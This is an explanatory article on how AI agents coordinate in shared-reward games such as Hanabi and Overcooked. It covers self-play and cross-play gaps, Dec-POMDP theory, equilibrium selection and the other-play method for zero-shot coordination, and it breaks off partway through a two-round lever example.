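# Coordination among AI agents in games with a shared goal: Hanabi, Overcooked and the problem of unfamiliar partners

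## The games, the rules and the basic terms

In a shared-reward game, also called a common-payoff or fully cooperative game, every player receives the same payoff, so no player has a reason to deceive or obstruct another. The difficulty is choosing actions that fit with what teammates are doing, often without seeing what they see or being able to ask them. AI researchers study this problem mainly with Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards, and Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen.

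Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a single learning method to train twelve Hanabi agents in separate runs. An agent here is a program with a policy, a rule for choosing an action from what it has seen and done so far. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of a possible 25 when playing with their own copies, but 2.52 when playing with one another, because they had settled on different codes. For example, one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but a partner from another run responded by playing its second card. Either meaning would have worked if both players had shared it. Such a code is a convention, a way of acting or signalling that depends on the partners sharing it and could just as well have been different.

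The word "cooperative" has another meaning in economics. Cooperative game theory covers players who have separate interests but can form coalitions and make binding agreements. Its questions are which coalitions will hold together and how their members should divide the proceeds. Neither question arises in Hanabi or Overcooked, because there is nothing to divide and no player can bind another to a plan. Shared-reward games like these belong to non-cooperative game theory, where each player chooses its own actions.

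Both games became research benchmarks in 2019. Hanabi, designed by Antoine Bauza, had won the Spiel des Jahres, the best-known prize for board games, in 2013, and researchers had been publishing programs for it since 2015. A team from DeepMind and Google Brain then released the Hanabi Learning Environment, open-source software in which agents can play the game. Bellemare's *A Cooperative Benchmark* announced the release, and *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed how the field should use it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified Overcooked because they knew of no environment designed to make coordination hard. Their paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used it to test whether agents that train with a model of human play make better partners for people.

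### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Each player holds five cards in a game of two or three people and four cards in a larger game. Players hold their cards facing outward, so everyone sees every hand except their own.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of the team's eight information tokens. The player names a colour or a rank in one teammate's hand and points out every card there that matches, as in "your first and third cards are red". Discarding a card recovers a token and is allowed only when the team has fewer than eight. A played card joins its colour's stack if it is the next in sequence, and completing a stack also recovers a token. A card that doesn't fit goes to the discard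 pile, and the team loses one of its three lives. After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. With two players there are 20 possible actions: five cards to play, five to discard, five colours to name and five ranks.

The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when someone draws the last card and every player has taken one more turn. Each card in the stacks is worth one point, for a perfect score of 25. Some deck orders make that score impossible, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out, so no policy can guarantee it.

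Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the tokens it starts with, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. That is too few to identify the colour and rank of all 25 cards that the team wants to play. Careless discards can also lose points. Once both green 2s are in the discard pile, no green card above 1 can score, so the team loses four points. Good teams therefore convey more with a hint than its literal content.

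Bard and colleagues work through an example from a four-player game. The red and blue stacks are empty, the white stack has reached 1 and the yellow stack 2. It is Player 0's turn. Player 1 holds a red 1, which would be useful now, and a yellow 1, which would not. Pointing out the 1s would leave Player 1 unsure which to play, so Player 0 instead points to the red 1 and says only that it is red.

The hint gives only the card's colour, but Player 1 can infer the rank by considering why Player 0 used a token on it. Player 2 holds a playable blue 1 that was also worth a hint, so Player 0 would have little reason to mention the red card unless it was playable too. The red stack is empty, so a playable red card must be a 1. Player 1 may also infer that another card in their hand is a 1 that cannot be played, because Player 0 named the colour rather than the rank.

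The colour of the card is a grounded signal, which means its content follows from the rules and needs no prior agreement. Player 1 infers the rank from Player 0's likely reasons for giving the hint, so the reliability of that inference depends on how well Player 1 understands the way Player 0 chooses hints.

Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. In the same position, Player 0 could tell Player 2, "this card is a 2". The card is the red 2, which cannot be played yet, but Player 2 is likely to mistake it for the white 2, which can. Player 1 moves first, sees the red 2 and foresees the mistake. Player 0 would risk this only if Player 1's newest card, or another card that Player 1 could easily single out, were the red 1 and Player 0 wanted Player 1 to play it at once. If Player 1 does so, the red 2 becomes playable, and the team adds two cards to the stacks using a single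 token. If Player 1 does not understand the hint, the team loses a life. People seem to know the risk, as Bellemare observes that players in a new group may not use finesses at all, or may wait until a teammate tries one.

Published Hanabi scores are not always comparable because researchers disagree about how to score games that end with the loss of the third life. Under the game's own rules, the team scores zero. Bard and colleagues follow this rule, as do *Expected Return Symmetries* and the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Much of the earlier research, and a 2018 Hanabi programming competition, counted the cards the team had played before it failed. Hu and colleagues did the same in a trial with human players because they considered it better suited to partners playing together for the first time. *The Convention Gap* (2026) calls the two counts "strict" and "partial"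 and records both for games between AI agents. A team that has stacked 15 cards when it loses its last life has a strict score of 0 and a partial score of 15.

The choice between partial and strict scoring probably matters little for agents that play with their own copies, since they rarely misread each other. Bard and colleagues found that it mattered considerably for unfamiliar partners, so a partial score for one such pair should not be compared with a strict score for another.

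### Overcooked

In the commercial game Overcooked, players control chefs who cook and serve meals within a time limit. The research version keeps only onions, dishes and soups. Two players move around a kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A player has six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing and "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the square the player is facing. At a counter, for example, the player can put down an onion. The dispensers of onions and dishes never run out. The aim is to deliver as many soups as possible within the time limit, which was 400 timesteps in the tests by Carroll and colleagues. Scores have no fixed maximum like Hanabi's 25, and a good score in one kitchen may be poor in another.

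The five original kitchens, or layouts, require different kinds of coordination. Cramped Room is a small shared space where the players easily collide, so they mainly have to keep out of each other's way. In Coordination Ring, the players travel between the bottom left and top right corners of a loop, and they block each other if they go round in opposite directions. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soups, so a good team divides the work that way. In Forced Coordination, the players cannot collide, but neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players can carry onions all the way round to the pots. Passing them across the counter is easy to overlook but works better, provided that the partner is there to pick them up.

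Carroll and colleagues illustrate how a team can fail in Asymmetric Advantages even though both players see everything. One soup is ready, and another pot still needs an onion. A human player is standing near the finished soup and a dish dispenser, while the agent faces the unfilled pot. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But the human seems about to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes its partner will always make the best move still heads for its own dish dispenser, so both players go to serve the same soup and nobody fills the pot.

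### The formal model

The standard model of such games is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: a team shares one reward, while each member sees only part of the situation and acts on its own. The name comes from Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a conference paper from 2000 that went online in 2013. In notation close to that of Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple

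⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

with the following parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Hanabi | In Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | two to five players | two players |
| S | the possible states, with probabilities for the starting state | all hands, the stacks, the discards, the undrawn cards, the tokens and lives, what hints have revealed, whose turn it is | where both players stand and face, what they carry, what is on the counters and in the pots |
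| Aᵢ | the actions of agent i | play, discard or hint; only "wait" when it is another player's turn | the six actions |
| T | the probability of each next state | chance enters when a player draws a card | fixed rules for movement, collisions and cooking |
| R | the reward, the same for everyone | a point for each card stacked; under strict scoring, the loss of all points with the third life | 20 for each soup |
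| Ωᵢ, O | what agent i can observe, and the probability of each observation | everything except its own cards and the order of the deck | the whole state |
| H, γ | the number of steps, and the discount on later rewards | the rules end the game | a time limit |

At each step every agent i chooses an action aᵢ, and together these form the joint action a. The state changes from s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), the team receives the reward R(s, a), and the agents receive observations o with probability O(o | a, s′). An agent's policy πᵢ gives the probability πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) of each action after a history τᵢ of the agent's own actions and observations. A joint policy π consists of one policy for each agent. Its value is the expected total reward,

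J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get. In a game of limited length, γ can be 1, and J(π) is then the average score.

The two games differ most in what the players can observe. In Hanabi, the players could reconstruct the whole position by pooling what they see. Such a game is a Dec-MDP, a special case that Bernstein and colleagues also defined. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked, each agent receives a complete description of the state. This makes the game a multi-agent Markov decision process, a simpler model in which agents have no private information to pass on. The state does not include the partner's policy in either game.

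Planning for a whole team is hard when each member acts on its own observations. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs of limited length with two or more agents. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. Amato's formula for the number of policies shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations, and the game lasts four steps. An agent can then meet 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 observation histories, so it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies. Two agents together have about a billion joint policies.

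### Self-play and cross-play

That calculation concerns a designer who chooses the whole team's policies. Self-play training works the same way, since the learning process controls every player. An agent plays many games with copies of itself, or with partners that learn alongside it, and adjusts its policy to raise J(π). *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's 1994 backgammon program. Self-play later produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. The term also covers testing an agent with the partners it trained with, and the self-play score of a joint policy is SP(π) = J(π).

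Hu and colleagues introduced the term cross-play for tests that pair agents from separate training runs. If π and ρ are two joint policies for a two-player game, the cross-play score, in the form used by Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, is

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [ J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂) ].

The formula averages over the two ways of seating the pair, since going first may matter. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) instead defines the cross-play return as the sum of the returns from the two seatings, which is twice the average.

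To assess a training method, researchers usually run it several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, and pair each resulting agent with itself and with every other agent. The scores form a square table. The mean of the diagonal is the average self-play score, and the mean of the other entries is the average cross-play score. The SP-XP gap is the self-play average minus the cross-play average. Hu and colleagues' 12 agents produce 12 self-play scores and 132 cross-play scores, with a gap of 23.97 − 2.52 = 21.45 points. Agents that play badly can also have a small gap. One approach that Hu and colleagues tried and abandoned produced agents that scored 1.04 with themselves and 1.06 with others.

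Researchers usually pair agents from separate runs of one program, which is easier than the better test of having independent teams each write their own program from the same description. To check how much this matters, Wolski and colleagues made 22 versions of other-play, a training method from Hu and colleagues that stops agents relying on arbitrary labels such as particular card colours. The versions differed in details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule. Wolski and colleagues trained eight agents with each version on Yokai, a newer alternative to Hanabi, and discarded the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. This is reassuring about the usual practice, but only for one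 method in one game. A single team also chose all the variations, and independent teams might differ in other ways.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Cross-play is meant to test zero-shot coordination, another term from Hu and colleagues. Several designers each build an agent for a game that the agents will play together. The designers may agree beforehand on a general training method but not on a strategy, and the agents get no time to learn about one another once they meet. The problem is to decide which training method the designers should agree on. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which must interact every day in traffic situations that nobody planned for.

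In zero-shot coordination, it is difficult to say exactly how much the designers may agree on. Hu and colleagues let them share a learning algorithm but no labels for the game's states, actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues formalized this assumption and found that an optimal solution relies on an arbitrary rule for choosing between equally good policies, the kind of choice zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They suggested a stricter version, in which designers share only high-level ideas and no code, parameters or random seeds. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* applies it to any unfamiliar partner, including people and agents trained by other methods, so two papers on "zero-shot coordination" may report quite different tests.

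Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005, and Stone, Kaminka and colleagues formally defined it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They give the example of a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a foreign park. Several strangers rush to help. They share a goal, but they do not all speak the same language, and none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. The challenge is to build a single agent that could join such a group and be useful. To compare two candidates, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a competent team from a pool, removing one member at random and letting each candidate in turn fill the empty place. The candidate with the higher total score over many draws is the better teammate.

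*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that characterise ad hoc teamwork: the agent cannot coordinate with its teammates beforehand, it cannot change their policies, and everyone shares an objective, although some may have other goals that do not conflict with it. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical.

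Hu and colleagues and Treutlein and colleagues see a deeper difference in how the partners are designed. In ad hoc teamwork, the teammates can be any agents, including ones that play very badly with strangers, and the newcomer usually learns about them during play and adapts. In zero-shot coordination, every designer prepares their agent to play with strangers. The designers can therefore look for a way of playing that they would all arrive at independently, which may not be the best reply to partners trained by self-play. This view seems more useful for interpreting experiments, because it draws attention to where the test partners came from.

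Bard and colleagues set two tasks for Hanabi. The self-play task is to find a joint policy with a high average score, either within 100 million turns of training or with no limit on computing. The second task, ad hoc team play, is one they expected to be harder. They recommend that the agent watch ten games that its future partners play among themselves and then join them for a single game, with at least 1,000 such trials for each set of partners. The aim was to encourage work on theory of mind, which is reasoning about what another player knows, believes or intends. Human beginners appear to use it from their first game, when they point out playable cards and trust such hints without having agreed to. The agents in Bard and colleagues' own ad hoc experiments could not use the sample games, so their scores with new partners depended only on whether the policies happened to be compatible.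 These experiments were in effect cross-play tests.

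## Theory: why a shared goal does not settle what to do

Self-play has been very successful in chess, Go and two-player poker, which are zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Theory gives good reason to expect agents trained by self-play to cope with unfamiliar opponents in such games. That reasoning does not hold in shared-reward games, even in one with only two players and two actions each.

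### Equilibrium as a guarantee

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose heads or tails with equal probability. A player who does so averages zero against any opponent, even one who knows the policy.

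The same holds in general. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy x and the second uses y. The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games states that

maxₓ min_y u(x, y) = min_y maxₓ u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most that the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to. Both equal v, the value of the game. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026) show that the equilibria of such a game are exactly the pairs of policies in which each player's policy achieves that player's guarantee. A first player with an equilibrium policy therefore averages at least v against any opponent.

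Players can therefore combine policies from different equilibria. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Against y′, x scores at least v because x is an equilibrium policy, and at most v because y′ is one too. The pair (x, y′) therefore yields exactly v, and neither player can improve on it. If two designers found different equilibria, their agents could play each other without either being worse off. Bard and colleagues point out that finding any equilibrium is therefore enough for a worst-case guarantee.

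Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that learners restricted to deterministic policies keep cycling through the same choices in matching pennies for as long as training lasts. An equilibrium policy may also miss chances to exploit a weak opponent, but an agent that has one does not need to know anything about who it will face.

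### Two best answers that do not mix

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a shared-reward game with the following payoffs.

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **First player chooses B** | 0 | 10 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. No outcome is better than either. But if one player chooses A and the other chooses B, they score nothing. A player who always chooses A is therefore not guaranteed to score above zero, even though A is part of a best equilibrium. Tossing a coin gives the best guarantee, an average of 5 with any partner, which is half of what players earn when their choices match.

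In each of 100 trials, Claus and Boutilier had a pair of learners play this game repeatedly. The pairs soon coordinated, about half on A and half on B. If players from different trials had then met without time to relearn, roughly half of the new pairs would have scored zero. The average score would have fallen from near 10 with the original partner (self-play) to near 5 with a new one (cross-play). Hu and colleagues' lever game poses the same problem with more options.

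Treating the team as a single agent that chooses a joint action gives the correct maximum, here 10, when everyone sees the full state. But as Garrido-Merchán explains, it does not determine which of several tied joint actions separate players should aim for. They still need a common tie-breaking rule or a shared source of randomness.

In a longer game the players may get a chance to recover. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) observes that players who see the whole state can each recompute every optimal joint policy from the current position. If both then follow one of these policies, they fail only when their choices clash immediately. Two cooks who meet head-on in Coordination Ring can still clash like this, because either could step back.

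*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a related failure in an Overcooked-style game. Agents that computed a Nash equilibrium at each stage did worse than agents whose method always yields a single equilibrium. The paper attributes this to inconsistent choices among equilibria from one stage or episode to the next. That explanation is plausible, but the two players could earn different rewards, so this was not strictly a shared-reward game.

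### The cost of a partner's mistake

In the matching game, two players who make no mistakes can still fail because they expect different things. Carroll and colleagues use two game trees to show what happens when a partner does make a mistake. In each tree, the agent chooses left or right, and then a human does. The payoffs below are consistent with both their cases.

| | Human then goes left | Human then goes right |
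|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 8 |
| **Agent goes right** | 3 | 7 |

Suppose first that the game is competitive, so the human wants the agent's payoff to be low. The agent expects a payoff of 1 if it goes left and 3 if it goes right, so it goes right. If the human then goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7 instead of 3. An agent that plans for the best possible opponent will do at least as well as it expects against a weaker one.

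Now suppose both players receive the payoff. The agent expects the human to pick the better branch each time, which makes left worth 8 and right worth 7, so it goes left. If the human mistakenly goes left as well, both players get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

The better choice depends on how reliable the human is. If the human errs with probability p, going left is worth 8 − 7p on average and going right is worth 7 − 4p. The agent should go left only if p is below one third. Self-play gives it no information about p, since its training partner makes only its own kinds of mistakes.

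Carroll and colleagues suggest that agents that had never played with humans in training did so well against experts at games like Go and StarCraft because those games are competitive. Mixed teams of people and agents have also done well in Dota and Capture the Flag. But those games are contests between teams, and they suspect that the agents' individual skill may have mattered more than their coordination.

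### When the best joint action is risky

Even when one joint action is clearly the best, players can fail to reach it. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, they can lose points if only one of them plays their part of the best joint action. The first player chooses a row of the payoff table and the second chooses a column. The averages are what each action earns when the other player chooses at random.

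| | b0 | b1 | b2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| **Average** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

Claus and Boutilier tested independent learners, which keep an estimate Q(a) for each of their own actions and ignore the partner's. After receiving reward r for action a, a learner updates its estimate by

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)),

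where λ is the learning rate. Early in training both players explore more or less at random, so the estimates move towards the averages in the table. The first player comes to favour a2 and the second b2, for 5 points. The second player then discovers that b1 pays 6 against a2. Once b1 has become a habit, the first player finds that a1 pays 7.

The learners stay at (a1, b1) because neither gains by switching alone. If only the first player switches, the payoff is 6 or −30, and if only the second switches, it is 0 or −30. To reach 11, both would have to switch at the same moment, which becomes less likely as they explore less. Claus and Boutilier argue that under standard conditions on learning and exploration, such learners almost surely end up at an equilibrium, but it need not be the best one.

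Knowing the payoffs doesn't help much. Claus and Boutilier also tried joint action learners, which observe the partner's actions and estimate the value of every combination of actions. These did little better, because their choices still depended on what they expected the partner to do. A first player who thinks the partner will choose either b0 or b1 needs to be about 77 per cent sure of b0 before a0 has the highest expected payoff.

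Their penalty game keeps the risk and adds a tie for the best outcome. Two joint actions yield 10 and a safe one yields 2, but if the players aim for different 10s, both receive a penalty k. All other combinations yield 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, the safe action averages 2/3 and each of the other two averages (10 + k)/3, so the safe action has the higher average when k is below −8. The larger the penalty, the less often the learners reached 10, and with k at −100 they were almost certain to end up with 2.

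One remedy is optimism, or rating an action by the best result the partner could make possible. In a preliminary test with k at −10, pure optimism did badly because it rated both routes to 10 equally and gave the players no way to agree on one. When Claus and Boutilier weighted the optimistic rating by the probability that the partner would choose the matching action, the learners reached 10 every time.

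Researchers now call this problem relative overgeneralisation. A learner that averages over its partner's behaviour undervalues an action that is excellent with the right reply and terrible with the wrong one. The problem also arises in games with many steps. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small gridworld where a partner's slip near the best location incurs a 10-point penalty. Ordinary learners settle at a safer but worse location, and an optimistic update makes the better one easier to reach. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game to test whether new algorithms can escape the safer equilibria.

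These remedies are for players who learn together. With a stranger, the cautious choice may well be right, because action a2 never scores below zero in the climbing game, while a0 can lose 30 points. A training method that reliably reaches the payoff of 11 trains each player to rely on its partner also choosing a0.

### Actions that are also messages

In the examples so far, players know everything about the game except what the partner will do. Private information adds another difficulty. According to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007), each agent must consider what the others might know and which policies they would use. If the partner can see an agent's actions, those actions are also evidence about what the agent knows.

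In one simple game, the first player sees a card that is equally likely to be red or blue. This player either presses a button, which loses the team a point, or waits, which leaves the score unchanged. The second player sees the choice but not the card and guesses the colour. A correct guess earns 10 points. Pressing the button is useful only as a signal. If both players follow the convention "press for red, wait for blue", the second player always guesses correctly and the team averages 9.5 points. The opposite convention, "press for blue, wait for red", works equally well. But if each player follows a different convention, every guess is wrong and the average is −0.5.

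The game has a third, worse equilibrium, in which the first player never presses, the second ignores the button and always guesses red, and the team averages 5. As in the climbing game, neither player can improve the result alone. Pressing would lose the team a point without changing the guess, and watching the button would reveal nothing because it is never pressed. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Bard and colleagues describe the same problem in Hanabi, where players might neither communicate on purpose nor attend to what others tell them.

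In the Hanabi example of the red 1, Player 1 learned the card's rank from the fact that Player 0 had chosen to mention it. Plays and discards can inform a partner in the same way. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make such inferences with Bayes' rule. If the acting player has a deterministic policy π, the rule is

P(h | a) ∝ P(h) · 1[π(h) = a].

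Here h is the private information the acting player might have, a is the action, and the last factor is 1 if π selects a when the player has h, and 0 otherwise. The observer discards every h for which the player would have acted differently and rescales the remaining probabilities so they sum to 1. In the button game, an observer who knows the convention "press for red" and sees a press is certain that the card is red.

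In tests on Hanabi, inferences of this kind left Foerster and colleagues' agents with 40 per cent less uncertainty about the hidden hands than the literal content of the hints alone. But the formula requires the observer to know π. These agents did, because they all knew the team's policies and shared the random seed used to select them. In the button game, an observer who applies the formula with the wrong policy becomes certain of the wrong colour.

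Such conventions are also hard to learn by trial and error. The meaning of an action depends on all the situations in which the player would choose it, so changing the action in one situation alters what it conveys in the others. If a pair that presses for red tries pressing for blue just once, it scores −1 instead of 10, although reversing the whole code would still score 10. Foerster and colleagues also point out that learners need randomness to explore, but randomness makes their actions less informative to a partner.

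### How hard it is to plan for a team

Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding a good joint policy for a Dec-POMDP of limited length is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. Formally, the problem is to decide whether any joint policy achieves an expected total reward of at least K within T steps. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer could write down and check a proposed solution in exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

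Planning for one agent that sees the whole state takes polynomial time. If the agent sees only part of the state, planning is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For two agents with private information, the estimated running time is doubly exponential, so each unit added to the size of the problem can roughly square the running time. This estimate rests on a widely held but unproved assumption, but the result that no polynomial-time algorithm exists does not.

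Bernstein and colleagues' proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team game. The puzzle is to decide whether a huge grid can be filled with certain types of square tile, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the game, each player sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the tiles break a rule, or if the players name different tiles for the same square. It can avoid any expected loss only if a valid tiling exists and both players answer from the same one. The hard part is preparing answers that fit together for every pair of squares the players might see.

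The theorem concerns the worst cases in a family of problems that can grow without limit, so it does not establish how hard a particular game of fixed size is, such as Hanabi with its 50 cards. Researchers have found very good policies for Hanabi, although finding the exact optimum may still be infeasible. Foerster and colleagues' agents averaged 24.174 points in two-player self-play, while the best known score for players who cheat by looking at their own cards is about 24.9.

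Some restricted families are also much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the planning problem for a Dec-MDP drops to NP-complete when no agent's actions affect what happens to the others or what they observe. If there is also a single shared goal state and all actions have equal costs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Neither Hanabi nor Overcooked meets these conditions, because Hanabi players draw from one deck and Overcooked players fill the same pots. The hardness theorem still does not apply to the original Overcooked, because both players see the whole state. Planning for the team then takes time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions, although the number of states can be very large. Carroll and colleagues found their model-based planning practical in only two of the five kitchens.

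The theorem also does not explain why agents fail with strangers. It concerns a planner who writes every player's policy. Such a planner can easily solve the game with two ways to score 10, but two strangers can still score zero in it. The tiling game has the same problem if the puzzle has several solutions. Two players who have each found a valid tiling will lose a point when chance shows them both a square where their tilings differ.

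## Theory: choosing a strategy for a partner never met

In zero-shot coordination, designers can agree on a training method but not on a strategy. In their paper on other-play, Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule the designers should choose. A learning rule takes in a Dec-POMDP and returns a policy. If designers apply a good rule separately, their policies should work together.

### The lever game

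Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Suppose every lever pays 1. The levers have no names that both players know, so neither player has a reason to prefer any lever. If both choose at random, they earn 1/10 on average.

Now lower the payoff of one lever to 0.9. The game has become slightly less generous, but strangers can do far better in it. If both choose at random among the nine levers that still pay 1, they match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both choose the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9 every time. Compromises don't help. Suppose each player chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. The average payoff is

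0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9,

which is highest at p = 1. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out from the rules alone. It would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.2, because 0.2 is more than 1/9.

Self-play never finds this answer, because a learner that controls both players can always match its own choice and so settles on one of the levers that pay 1. Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random seeds. The self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 in both cases.

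Pulling the 0.9 lever is right only if the partner's designer is also preparing for unfamiliar partners. Partners trained by self-play never pull it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an ad hoc agent paired with such partners should instead guess among the other nine levers, for an average score of 0.11.

### Symmetries and other-play

To generalise from the lever game, Hu and colleagues define which differences in a game are only differences in labelling. A symmetry φ swaps the names of states, actions and observations in a way that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the notation used earlier, it satisfies

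T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a),

R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a),

O(φ(o) | φ(a), φ(s′)) = O(o | a, s′)

for all states, actions and observations. The lever game has 9! = 362,880 such relabellings, one for each way of rearranging the levers that pay 1. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Ranks have no such freedom, because players must build each stack from 1 to 5 and the deck contains more 1s than 5s.

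A symmetry also turns a policy π into another policy, φ(π), which does the same things under different names:

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

If π hints red to mean "discard your first card", φ(π) might hint blue to mean the same thing. The score stays the same when both players change their labels in the same way, but it may fall sharply when only one does.

Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the score of two policies that learned together. Other-play instead maximises

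J_OP(π) = E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

the average score when the partner's policy undergoes a random relabelling, with every symmetry equally likely. Suppose both players always pull the same lever, and it pays 1. They score 1 in self-play, but their other-play value is only 1/9, because the relabelling moves the partner to each of the nine levers equally often. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a pair that uses it keeps its 0.9.

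Hu and colleagues also give a proof that designers should agree on other-play. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score, so a second random symmetry ψ can act on both:

J_OP(π) = E_φ,ψ[ J(ψ(π₁), ψ(φ(π₂))) ].

Since φ is equally likely to be any symmetry, the combination of φ and then ψ is also equally likely to be any symmetry, whatever ψ is. Writing χ for the combination gives

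J_OP(π) = E_ψ,χ[ J(ψ(π₁), χ(π₂)) ],

where ψ and χ are independent. J_OP is therefore the team's score when each player follows its own random labels. Designers who share no labels are always in this position, because a learning rule that cannot distinguish π from φ(π) must return each of them equally often. The highest value of J_OP is the most they can expect.

Other-play is therefore the best "meta-equilibrium", a pair of learning rules from which neither designer gains by switching alone. A designer who switched would only produce a different pair of randomly labelled policies, and other-play has already selected the highest-scoring pair.

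Training requires only a small change to self-play, and the learning algorithm stays the same. At the start of each game, the program draws a separate random symmetry for each agent. It translates everything the agent observes into that agent's labels and translates the agent's actions back before carrying them out. In Hanabi, a card that one agent sees as red may look blue to its partner, and the pairing of colours changes from game to game. A code in which "red" means "discard" then no longer helps, so the agents do not learn it. With this change, the learning method that had averaged 2.52 points in cross-play averaged 15.32.

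Some codes still work after the colours are shuffled. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a meaning that a partner from another training run had no way to guess.

### Ties between equally good answers

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the proof. The proof shows that designers should maximise J_OP, but it assumes that everyone who does so will arrive at compatible policies.

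The label-free coordination game formalizes the assumption that designers share no labels. Each designer receives a copy of the same Dec-POMDP with the names of its players, states, actions and observations randomly shuffled, and trains a whole team on that copy. The policies are then translated back into the original names. The first designer supplies player 1, the second supplies player 2, and both receive the resulting expected score. The label-free coordination problem is to find the single learning algorithm that achieves the highest expected score when every designer uses it.

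Other-play can fail in a small example of this problem. Two players each choose between two levers in two rounds. They gain a point in each round if they match and lose a point if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. The levers have no labels, so the players have to choose at random in the first round. If they differ, they have to choose at random again, but if they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching.

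"Repeat" and "switch" are equally good. Half the time the players match at first and then match again, for 2 points. Otherwise they lose a point and average 0 in the second round. The expected total is

½ × 2 + ½ × (−1 + 0) = ½.

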